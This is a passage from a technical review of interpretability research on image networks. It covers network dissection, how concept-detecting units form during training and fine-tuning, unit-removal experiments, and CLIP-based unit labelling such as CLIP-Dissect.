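Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, compared a large number of self-supervised networks without looking at units. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters, so that photographs with similar values in a network were in the same cluster. Then they trained a linear model to predict a photograph's cluster from labels for its objects, scene, materials, textures and other properties. The score depends on how much the labels reduce uncertainty about the cluster:

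$$I = H(\text{cluster}) - H(\text{cluster} \mid \text{labels})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The researchers rescale the result so that 100 means the labels determine the cluster completely. Clustering depends only on distances, so rotating a layer would not change its score. The test measures whether a network groups images in ways people can describe, even if no single unit matches a concept.

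| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.2 | 94.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 71.5 | 79.1 |
| DINO | 68.7 | 81.5 |
| MoCo v1 | 55.9 | not tested |

The MoCo networks use contrastive training. A program makes two altered versions of a photograph, for example by cropping it in two different ways, and the network learns to produce similar outputs for these versions and different outputs for other photographs.

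Supervised networks scored highest, but the test gave them an advantage because its labels included the 1,000 ImageNet classes they had learned to predict.

The change from MoCo v1 to v3 is more informative because neither was trained with labels. Adding texture labels to the ImageNet classes raised MoCo v1's score by 1.0 point but slightly lowered MoCo v3's. MoCo v3's groups depended less on texture and more on the kind of object shown. This supports the idea that the early networks had so many texture detectors partly because their training methods were weak.

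### Dissecting a contrastive network

*UniMoCo* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct check on the 2017 result. It uses network dissection to compare ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so neither the architecture nor the images could explain a difference.

They also varied the share of photographs with labels. In ordinary contrastive training, a photograph's only match is another version of itself. Dai and colleagues also treated two photographs with the same label as a match. Their training minimizes

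$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{+}\sum_{-} e^{\,s_- - s_+}\Big)$$

where $s_+$ is the similarity to a match and $s_-$ is the similarity to a photograph that isn't one. The value is low when every match is more similar than every other photograph. Without labels there is only one match, and the formula reduces to the one used by MoCo v2.

The table shows each network's accuracy on ImageNet and its score for locating objects after further training on Pascal VOC:

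| Training | Photographs with labels | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (MoCo v2) | 0% | 71.1% | 57.4 |
| Contrastive | 10% | 72.0% | 57.4 |
| Contrastive | 30% | 75.1% | 57.7 |
| Contrastive | 60% | 76.2% | 57.8 |
| Contrastive | 100% | 76.4% | 57.8 |
| Standard classification | 100% | 76.5% | 53.5 |

MoCo v2, which was trained without labels, had more detectors in its last convolutional layer than the standard classifier did. This contradicts the general claim that self-supervised training produces fewer interpretable units.

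Among the contrastive networks, the number of detectors rose steadily with the share of labelled photographs. When all the photographs were labelled, contrastive training produced more detectors than standard classification, so the number of detectors also depends on how training uses the labels.

The number of unique detectors, the method's official measure, showed no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the labels. Dai and colleagues suggest this may be because dissection gives each unit only its best-matching concept and leaves out any others it matches.

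The researchers also found that the total number of detectors followed the object detection scores more closely than the number of unique detectors did. The total didn't follow ImageNet accuracy, since the standard classifier was the most accurate network but had fewer detectors than MoCo v2. The rotation argument applies less directly here, because the researchers retrained the networks for object detection instead of only adding a linear classifier. But six networks with the same architecture are still too few to establish that detectors improve transfer.

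Dai and colleagues discuss only the total number of detectors, which could rise because of more texture detectors as easily as more object detectors. Their result shows that networks can develop many detectors without labels, but not whether contrastive networks have as many object detectors as supervised ones.

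## How detectors form in training and change in fine-tuning

Most of the comparisons so far used fully trained networks. Bau and colleagues dissected one network repeatedly during training to see when its detectors appeared. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues followed the network for longer. They also retrained finished networks for a new task and checked how many units kept their labels.

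### Snapshots of a scene network

The researchers examined the conv5 layer of an AlexNet as it learned to classify Places205 photographs. Each training iteration uses 256 photographs and updates the weights once. The usual run lasts 300,000 iterations, but Bau and colleagues continued to 2.4 million and Zhou and colleagues to 3 million.

| Iterations | Photographs processed | Passes through Places205 | Event |
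|---|---|---|---|
| 2,446 | 0.6 million | 0.3 | unit 138 already matches snowy mountains |
| about 10,000 | 2.6 million | 1 | object and part detectors begin to appear |
| 300,000 | 77 million | 32 | usual end of training |
| 3,000,000 | 768 million | 320 | last snapshot |

Object and part detectors therefore begin to appear only about 3% of the way through a normal training run, when the network has trained on each photograph about once. Unit 138 becomes a detector for "mountain snowy" even earlier, but that is probably one of Broden's scene labels, so it doesn't contradict the later start for objects and parts.

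Both papers plot the detector counts well past 300,000 iterations, but neither discusses whether training beyond that point adds detectors.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that interpretability changes most in the first 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and that longer training generally leaves less redundancy.

### Detectors and accuracy

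Zhou and colleagues plotted the network's accuracy on new photographs alongside its detector counts. Both rise during training, with accuracy going from about 0.5%, the rate for guessing among 205 categories, to around 50%. They don't report how closely the two curves match, and even a close match would be weak evidence that detectors improve accuracy, because training changes many things at once.

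A better test is to change the detectors and see whether accuracy follows. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, did this by rewarding networks during training for having units that match many different concepts. They used CLIP's text encoder to turn each Broden label into a list of numbers, so that labels with similar meanings are close together. Each unit's position is a weighted average of these labels, with more weight on the labels it matches best. Their measure of variety is

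$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \min_j \|u_j - f(a_i)\|$$

where $A$ is the set of labels, $f(a_i)$ is the position of label $i$, and $u_j$ is the position of unit $j$. The value is low when every label has a unit nearby. The researchers added $d$ to the quantity that training minimizes, using part of Places365:

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Interpretable units | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
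| ResNet-18 | standard | 47.5% | 106 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | rewarded for variety | 48.3% | 148 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | standard | 49.1% | 544 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | rewarded for variety | 49.3% | 361 | 0.27 |

ResNet-18 gained both accuracy and interpretable units. ResNet-50 lost a third of its interpretable units without losing accuracy. Like the rotation experiment, this suggests that accuracy doesn't depend directly on how many units match a concept. Variety might matter more, but the added term could also have helped ResNet-18 in some other way, as regularization often does.

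Khan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with a learning rate that was much too high. Its accuracy reached only 3%, and its units stayed clustered around similar concepts, with a $d$ of 0.47. Normal training spread the units out, mostly in its early stages.

### Whether textures come before objects

Bau and colleagues found no evidence that conv5 units become texture or material detectors during training before they become object or part detectors. One might expect that progression because later layers of a finished network have more object detectors than early layers.

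Individual units did change, however. Of the six that Zhou and colleagues tracked, two detected roads at first. Unit 74 then became a car detector and unit 108 an airplane detector.

These findings are compatible because roads, cars and airplanes all count as objects in Broden. A unit that switches from roads to cars gets a new label but stays in the same category. The switch may still be from a simple concept to a more complex one, but the categories are too broad to show this. A unit can recognize a road from a patch of smooth gray, while a car has a more distinctive shape.

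The road units may have become vehicle detectors because cars are usually on roads, and airplanes in photographs are often on runways, which look much like roads. A unit that at first responds to the whole area could come to respond more strongly to the vehicle, and its label would change once the most active region covered more vehicle than road. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

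Khan and colleagues found a clearer progression in a ResNet-18, which they trained on 365,000 Places365 photographs for 40 epochs. After the first epoch, units in the last group of layers matched lines, patterns and textures, and one was labelled "zigzagged". No units in that group counted as object or scene detectors until later in training.

Part of this agrees with the AlexNet result. One epoch was only about 1,400 batches of 256 photographs, well before AlexNet's object detectors appeared. The results disagree about whether units match textures before they match objects. Khan and colleagues mainly used CLIP-Dissect to label units, but they report the same overall pattern with network dissection, so the labelling method probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The networks differed in architecture and amount of training data, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

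Early labels for simple concepts may also be weak evidence of learning. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues repeatedly trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removed 40% of its weights and reset the rest to their original random values. The number of interpretable units rose even though the remaining weights were untrained. Some units came to match colors only because certain weights were gone. Training had determined which weights to remove, so the result wasn't pure chance, but it shows that a unit can match a simple concept without any lasting change to its remaining weights.

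Networks do not necessarily lose textures as they learn objects. *FastCAV* (2025) tracked Broden's textures in a ResNet-50 during ImageNet training. It looked for a direction in each layer, rather than a single unit, that separated images with a texture from other images. These directions separated the images more accurately as training went on, with large jumps when the learning rate was cut to a tenth. A texture can therefore become easier to find in a layer even if fewer units have it as their top label.

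The detectors that form also depend on the training objective. Khan and colleagues compared ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The two networks had similar kinds of detectors until about the fifth epoch and then diverged. By the end of training, the last group of layers had 30 color units and one dog unit in the adversarially trained network, compared with two color units and 15 dog units in the ordinary network.

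### Transformers and CLIP

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features through training in a small vision transformer, which they trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from its layers, and called a feature class-specific if its activation for its top ImageNet class was more than twice that for any other class.

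| Epoch | Active features | Class-specific | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

Most of the increase in the share came in the first 100 epochs. Features stabilized earlier in deeper layers than in shallow ones. Early in training, the layer where a feature was easiest to detect often shifted toward the input. If convolutional networks behave similarly, a concept that disappears from conv5 might have moved to conv4, and snapshots of conv5 alone would miss it. But the study covers a single architecture, and an autoencoder trained at one epoch may miss a feature that another autoencoder found.

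Some units change meaning during training. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP network with 55,296 output units, of which fewer than 1% are active for a typical image. They looked at the words and images that activated each unit most at five points in training. One unit went from "goatee" to Ryan Gosling to David Beckham. Another changed from eye makeup to conjunctivitis, and a third narrowed from soccer players to Lionel Messi.

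The old and new concepts usually share a visible feature, such as a man's face or a red eye. Qin and colleagues leave open whether these changes reflect new knowledge or just noise in training.

### Moving a network to a new task

Fine-tuning trains a network that has already learned another task. The output layer has to change to fit the new categories, but the other layers start from their existing weights. This is faster than training from random weights and is especially useful when there are few labelled images. It also makes units easier to compare before and after, because unit 15 after fine-tuning is still the original unit 15 with adjusted weights.

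Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet in both directions between ImageNet and Places365. The networks became almost as accurate as those trained from scratch, in less time. In conv5, just over half of the units kept their concept:

| Direction | Kept their concept | Changed | Number of different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Places365 | 139 of 256 (54%) | 117 | fell, then rose |
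| Places365 to ImageNet | 135 of 256 (53%) | 121 | fell slowly |

The object counts fit the earlier finding that scene networks detect a wider range of objects. Chance can't explain why so many units kept their labels. If each unit drew a new label at random from 64 equally common ones, only about four of the 256 would keep theirs.

The changes also suit the new tasks. In the network fine-tuned on Places365, two dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as pasture and corral. In the network fine-tuned in the other direction, several units became dog detectors, including one that previously detected hair.

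Unit 15 made a more surprising change, from detecting white dogs in the ImageNet network to detecting waterfalls after fine-tuning on Places365. White dogs and waterfalls both look pale and textured. Gradient descent adjusts existing weights in small steps, so turning a white-dog detector into a waterfall detector may take less change than building a waterfall detector from scratch.

Zhou and colleagues sorted all 117 units that changed in this direction by what the old and new concepts had in common:

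| Similarity between old and new concept | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 47 | 40% |
| Texture | 31 | 26% |
| Color | 18 | 15% |
| Type of object | 13 | 11% |
| No clear similarity | 8 | 7% |

This suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a unit already responds to. But people can find some resemblance between many pairs of concepts, and the study reports no comparison with random pairs. If raters also found similarities in most random pairs, the 93% would be much weaker evidence of reuse.

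### Fine-tuning for narrow tasks

ImageNet and Places365 both cover a wide range of everyday things. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three vision transformers and a ResNet-50 on the narrower tasks of distinguishing 200 bird species and sorting microscope images of blood cells into eight types. Fine-tuning generally left the models with fewer distinct concepts, and those that remained were more relevant to the task.

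Khan and colleagues saw a similar shift when they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 on photographs of retinas to detect eye damage from diabetes. The share of object and scene units fell, while texture and material units stayed the same or increased. After fine-tuning, most of the interpretable units matched textures. This is plausible because small dots are among the signs of the disease.

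The images used for labelling limit what these studies can find. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled units with ImageNet and Broden photographs, and Khan and colleagues used Broden alone. Neither collection is designed to represent medical images. A unit that detects a particular kind of retinal damage might get the label "dotted" because dotted fabric is the closest match. Part of an apparent loss of concepts could therefore be a shift to concepts that these photographs don't show.

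### Changed and unchanged labels

A unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, so it can change suddenly even when all the scores change gradually. Unit 15 was labelled "white" and then "crystalline" before it settled on "waterfall". The invented scores below show how this could happen:

| Stage | Dog | White | Crystalline | Waterfall | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.010 | dog |
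| Early | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.015 | white |
| Middle | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.032 | crystalline |
| End | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.090 | waterfall |

In this example, the unit is labelled "white" only because its dog score has fallen. Its score for "white" hardly changes, and it never becomes a good detector of white things. The unit does change from detecting dogs to detecting waterfalls, but the labels in between mean little because every score in the two middle stages is below 0.04, too low for the unit to count as a detector of anything.

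The set of test images adds more uncertainty. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a unit's chosen label can fall short of the best one when the images are a random sample. For IoU, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is no more than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2C/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $C$ is the number of concepts and $n$ is the number of independent examples in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. With 1,197 concepts, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.046, which is larger than the cut-off for a detector. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 216,000 examples, more than three times the number of images in Broden.

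This is a worst-case limit, and typical errors are probably much smaller. Using the same images before and after fine-tuning also removes some of the noise. Still, when two concepts score 0.051 and 0.050 for a unit, a switch in its label from one to the other is poor evidence that the unit has changed much. Yan and colleagues propose relabelling a unit on many random resamples of the images to get a set of likely concepts. If the sets from before and after fine-tuning didn't overlap, that would be much stronger evidence of a real change.

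Whether a unit seems to move away from textures during training can also depend on the labelling method. Khan and colleagues found a ResNet-18 unit that seemed to do so under only one of two methods: CLIP-Dissect matched it to a texture, while network dissection labelled it "amphitheater". Rows of seats look like stripes, so both labels could describe the same response.

A unit can also change while keeping its label. It could switch from white dogs to brown dogs, or its IoU for "dog" could fall from 0.12 to 0.05, and its label would still be "dog". So some of the 54% of units that kept their concept may have changed considerably, while some of the other 46% may have barely changed, switching labels only because their top two concepts had nearly equal IoU. Comparing two late snapshots from an ordinary training run would show how many labels switch without a new task.

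Labels also can't show whether a change matters to the network's predictions. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) tests this by undoing changes in units and measuring how much accuracy drops. A large drop means the change was important for recognizing a class, whatever label the unit had before or after. For VGG-16, the paper compares epochs 5, 21 and 207, when training accuracy was closest to 25%, 50% and 75%.

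## What happens when detector units are removed

A unit's IoU depends only on the layers up to and including its own, so it doesn't measure whether later layers use the unit. If the next layer gave a lamp unit a weight of zero, the unit would match lamps as well as before but have no effect on the output. A lamp label therefore can't show that the network relies on lamps to recognize bedrooms.

Researchers can test how removing a detector unit affects accuracy by forcing its output to zero at every position in every image, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and measuring accuracy again. They don't retrain the network, because retraining could adjust the remaining weights to make up for the missing unit. Bau and colleagues point out that compressed networks can lose many units and recover their accuracy through retraining.

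### Class-selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used removal to question whether easily interpreted units matter. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

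The researchers removed units one at a time from a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

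Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods based on studying them could be misleading. DeepMind (2018) wrote in a summary for general readers that "cat neurons" may be easier to interpret but are not more important. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reported that deleting such units improved classification.

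However, class selectivity is different from matching a concept. A lamp unit that is active in bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms would have low selectivity for any one of these classes, even if it matched lamps very well. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features, so their result may not apply to the detectors that network dissection finds.

### Damage to individual classes

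Zhou and colleagues replied in 2018 that overall accuracy does not show most of the damage caused by removing units. They removed units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet and Places365, and measured the accuracy of each class separately.

One conv5 unit in the Places365 AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, even a drop from 100% to zero in one class lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

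Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

These figures are the largest of 365 drops, so some would look big by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer, set one of the new axes to zero and rotated the values back. Chance affects this test in the same way, but removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a unit did.

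They also removed several units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced performance on a given class. Removing five units lowered performance on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less to overall accuracy, but found that removing them did more damage to the worst-hit class. Removing units with a high IoU also did more damage to one class, though the relationship was weaker. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such units contribute to many classes, as a unit that detects beds would.

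Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a unit's concepts could predict its role. Using units from three copies of AlexNet, they trained a simple classifier to predict which scene class a unit's removal would hurt most, given the unit's IoU with every Broden concept. On units from two other copies, it was right 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. Class selectivity did about equally well, at 38.1%. This is some of the best evidence that dissection's scores carry information about how a network uses its units, because the scores were computed first and then tested by removing units.

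### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out two limits of removing single units. Several units may carry the same information, in which case removing one has little effect even if the information is essential. Also, removing a unit only tests a network that learned with that unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop such a unit.

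They therefore changed the training, by minimizing

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it.

| Network | Training images | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (ordinary training) | 51.6% |
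| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.12 | no significant change from 51.6% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower than usual | no change |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower than usual | about 2 points lower |

Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network, in one case to about 25%. To check whether the penalty had just moved the selectivity to other directions, the researchers searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective.

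So a network can classify well without class-selective units, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary network uses the ones it has. The penalty applied only to selectivity for classes, so a network trained with it could still have a unit that detects beds, provided the unit was active in many kinds of scene.

### Removing the ski resort units

In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed units from conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 they had dissected layer by layer. For each of the 365 scene classes, they measured the network's balanced accuracy in distinguishing that class from all the others, where chance is 50%.

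For "ski resort", the four units whose individual removal did the most damage were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked all 512 units this way on training images, then removed groups of them and tested the network on separate validation images:

| Units left in conv5_3 | "Ski resort" accuracy (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
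| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy understates the damage. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, the first three figures correspond to recognizing about 63% of ski resorts with all units, 28% without the top four and 7% without the top 20.

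The 20 units also matter to other classes. Ski resorts are one class in 365, so they account for less than 0.3 points of the 0.7-point fall in overall accuracy. The rest must come from other scenes, as expected if units for snow and trees also help the network recognize those scenes.

Across the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average. Keeping only those 20 units lowered it by 3.6% on average. For some classes, removing the least important units improved accuracy.

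Bau and colleagues conclude that the network breaks the recognition of a scene into simpler problems, such as detecting snow and trees. The removal results show that recognizing each class depends mostly on a few units. They are weaker evidence about the labels, because the researchers chose the 20 units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and some of the 20 may not match any concept.

For a network that generates pictures of churches, they instead chose units by label, removing the 20 with the highest IoU for trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while other objects such as buildings stayed the same. This tests the label more directly, because the units were chosen for their match with trees and removing them reduced the trees.

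### Why important units match concepts better

Bau and colleagues also counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average is about three classes per unit. Units that were important to more classes had higher IoU scores, while those important to one class or none were harder to interpret.

This is only a correlation, and both variables could depend on how common a concept is. Trees appear in many outdoor scenes, so a tree unit can help with many classes. Very rare concepts such as "airplane" also tend to get low scores, because they have a lower maximum IoU and probably less accurate masks. Comparing units whose concepts are equally common would help rule this out.

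The rotation experiment also suggests that the match itself isn't what makes a unit useful.

### What zeroing does to later layers

Removal can also do damage that has nothing to do with lost information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects:

- **Deletion:** later layers lose what the unit contributed about the image.
- **Spoofing:** the replacement value acts as false information. The network may treat the image as a different one, or the later layers may receive a combination of values that never occurred in training.

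If the snow unit is set to zero when the network processes a photograph of a ski resort, the network still detects mountains, trees and houses, but no snow. It could then misclassify the scene as a mountain village in summer. Some of the lost accuracy would come from this false evidence that there is no snow.

Li and Janson reduce spoofing by replacing a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. On one task with the language model GPT-2, this caused 11.1% as much damage as zeroing the output for the median component.

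That figure may not carry over to image classifiers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that zero is an arbitrary value that need not be neutral, but after ReLU, zero is a normal value for a detector when its object is absent. Morcos and colleagues compared two replacement values in their CIFAR-10 networks and found that zero did less damage than each unit's average activation. Still, normal values for single units can form an abnormal combination, particularly when 492 of 512 are zero. This could partly explain why overall accuracy fell to 2.1%. The 77.7% for ski resorts is more impressive given such unusual inputs to the later layers.

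Bau and colleagues also found some evidence of which units matter without zeroing them. They made tiny changes to a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 altered images, the units whose activity changed most were those that the removal experiments had shown to be important for the original class or the new one.

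### Whether the label names the contribution

Even a perfect removal test would show only that a unit matters for a class, not why. The snow unit's label describes the top 1% of its values, but removal sets all of them to zero. If the unit also responds moderately to bright skies, the network might use those weaker responses to recognize ski resorts, and removing the unit would do the same damage as if the network relied on its response to snow. Setting only the top 1% of values to zero would help to show which responses the network uses.

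Another approach is to change the image. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a generative model to erase volcanoes and steam trains from Places365 photographs. The activations of the ResNet-50 units with those labels fell to almost zero. This is evidence that the labels describe what activates the two units, but not that they describe what the units contribute to the output.

Where a feature is active can be misleading too, especially in transformers, which mix information from across the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced which image patches caused a feature to activate, and often these were not the patches where it was active. One feature in a CLIP transformer seemed to detect open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose to activate.

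In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated how much every unit in several layers of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top class for each image. Some highly active units lowered the score. A unit can therefore detect something accurately and count as evidence against a class, which its label would not show.

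They then grouped units by these contributions and, for comparison, by their activations. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, eliminating a class took fewer removals when units were chosen by contribution than by activation. Removing 2% of a layer's units greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but left other classes largely unaffected. Network dissection uses only activations, so its labels may be a poor guide to which units to remove.

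Other recent tests suggest that groups of units matter more than single ones. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used CIFAR-10 images that a convolutional network had classified correctly. Zeroing the eight filters most closely linked to each image's class reduced accuracy from 100% to 61.7%, and no single filter accounted for the drop. Zeroing random filters reduced accuracy by only 3.6 points.

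In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) compared blurring parts of an image with suppressing features inside a ConvNeXt that identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma selected eight sparse autoencoder features with recognizable meanings, such as landing gear and cabin windows. Predictions got worse when the parts of the image where these features were most active were blurred. Suppressing the features had much smaller effects and didn't change the final predictions. The landing gear probably matters to this classifier, but blurring it affects every feature that depends on that part of the image, while suppression removes only one.

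## Labelling units with CLIP and language models

Network dissection can only assign labels from its concept list, and adding a concept to Broden means outlining it in every image where it appears. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit that responds to splashes of water, a concept with no clear equivalent on the lists that dissection uses. Another unit, in a scene network, is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone, a pattern that no list of single objects could capture.

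A fixed list also ties the labels to a fixed set of images. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, dissected a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species. They had no suitable masks for the bird photographs, so they first tried ADE20K's everyday scenes. One of the best matches was "pool table", which has nothing to do with how the network tells birds apart, even though its IoU of 0.328 would normally suggest an excellent detector.

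Since 2022, researchers have got around both restrictions with models that already connect pictures to words.

### How CLIP compares images with text

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a word or sentence into a list of the same length. Both lists are positions in a shared space, where a photograph should lie close to its caption. CLIP has become a standard tool for searching, recognizing and segmenting images, according to *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026).

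The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If $I$ is the position of an image and $T$ is the position of a text, both written as vectors scaled to length 1, their similarity is the dot product $I \cdot T$. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

CLIP learns from batches of images paired with captions. A batch of 100 pairs has 10,000 possible image-caption combinations, of which only 100 are correct. Training raises the similarity of the correct combinations and lowers that of the other 9,900. MoCo's contrastive training uses the same idea, but matches each image with another version of itself instead of a text.

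A trained CLIP model can sort photographs into categories that nobody chose in advance. Given the words "kitchen", "hangar" and "beach", it picks the one most similar to the photograph. The similarities can also be turned into probabilities:

$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{\,a\, I_i \cdot T_m}}{\sum_j e^{\,a\, I_i \cdot T_j}}$$

Here $t_m$ is one of the words, $x_i$ is the image, and $a$ is a constant that controls how strongly the best match outweighs the others. Because the text encoder accepts any phrase, a researcher can add a category by typing its name.

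### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng applied this to unit labelling in *CLIP dissect*, published in 2022. Their method, CLIP-Dissect, takes the network to study, a set of unlabelled images and a list of words. They mostly used the 20,000 most common English words, with images from ImageNet's validation set and from Broden, but did not use Broden's labels.

The method has three steps:

1. Pass every image and every word through CLIP, and calculate the similarity of each pair, $P_{i,m} = I_i \cdot T_m$. The result is a matrix with one row per image and one column per word. For 50,000 images and 20,000 words, it has a billion entries.
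2. Run the same images through the network under study. Average each activation map to get one number per image. For unit $k$, these numbers form a list, $q_k$.
3. Compare $q_k$ with each column of the matrix, and label the unit with the word that fits best:

$$\text{label}_k = \arg\max_m \; \text{sim}(t_m, q_k; P)$$

The method searches for a word that CLIP matches closely to the images that activate the unit. The matrix from the first step doesn't depend on the network, so it can be reused for other networks.

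Much depends on the function sim. Cosine similarity between $q_k$ and a column is an obvious choice, but it worked badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng instead use a function they call SoftWPMI, short for soft weighted pointwise mutual information. With their settings, it is

$$\text{sim}(t_m, q_k; P) = \sum_x \log\big[1 + w_k(x)\,(p(t_m \mid x) - 1)\big] - \log p(t_m)$$

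The first term measures how well the word fits the unit's top images. The weight $w_k(x)$ is the assumed probability that image $x$ is a true example of what the unit detects. It falls steadily from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the 100th, and is zero for the rest. An image with zero weight adds log 1 = 0, so only the top 100 images affect this term.

Because these weights are slightly below 1, a few odd images among the 100 can lower a word's score only by a limited amount. With a weight of exactly 1, an image would add $\log p(t_m \mid x)$, and a single image with a probability near zero could drastically lower the score of an otherwise good word. With a weight of 0.97, the lowest value an image can add is log 0.03, or about −3.5. For the top image, the limit is log 0.002, or about −6.2.

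The second term penalizes words that would fit almost any unit. Oikarinen and Weng estimate $p(t_m)$ by averaging the word's fit over all the units in the layer. Suppose "animal" fits a unit's images twice as well as "terrier" does, but fits the average unit ten times as well. The penalty outweighs the better fit, so "terrier" gets the higher score. A unit's label can therefore depend on which other units are labelled alongside it, which never happens in network dissection.

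CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while network dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware.

CLIP-Dissect can correctly label a unit with a concept that appears in none of the images. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the output units of an ImageNet network, whose correct labels are the class names. They used photographs from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. The top images for one heron unit included dolphins and dinosaurs. Network dissection couldn't do this, since the IoU for a concept with no labelled pixels is always zero.

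A label may therefore name something the unit never responded to in the test. The label "heron" is then a best guess based on pictures of other things. Researchers can check the guess for an output unit against its class name, but a hidden unit doesn't have one.

### What the method loses without masks

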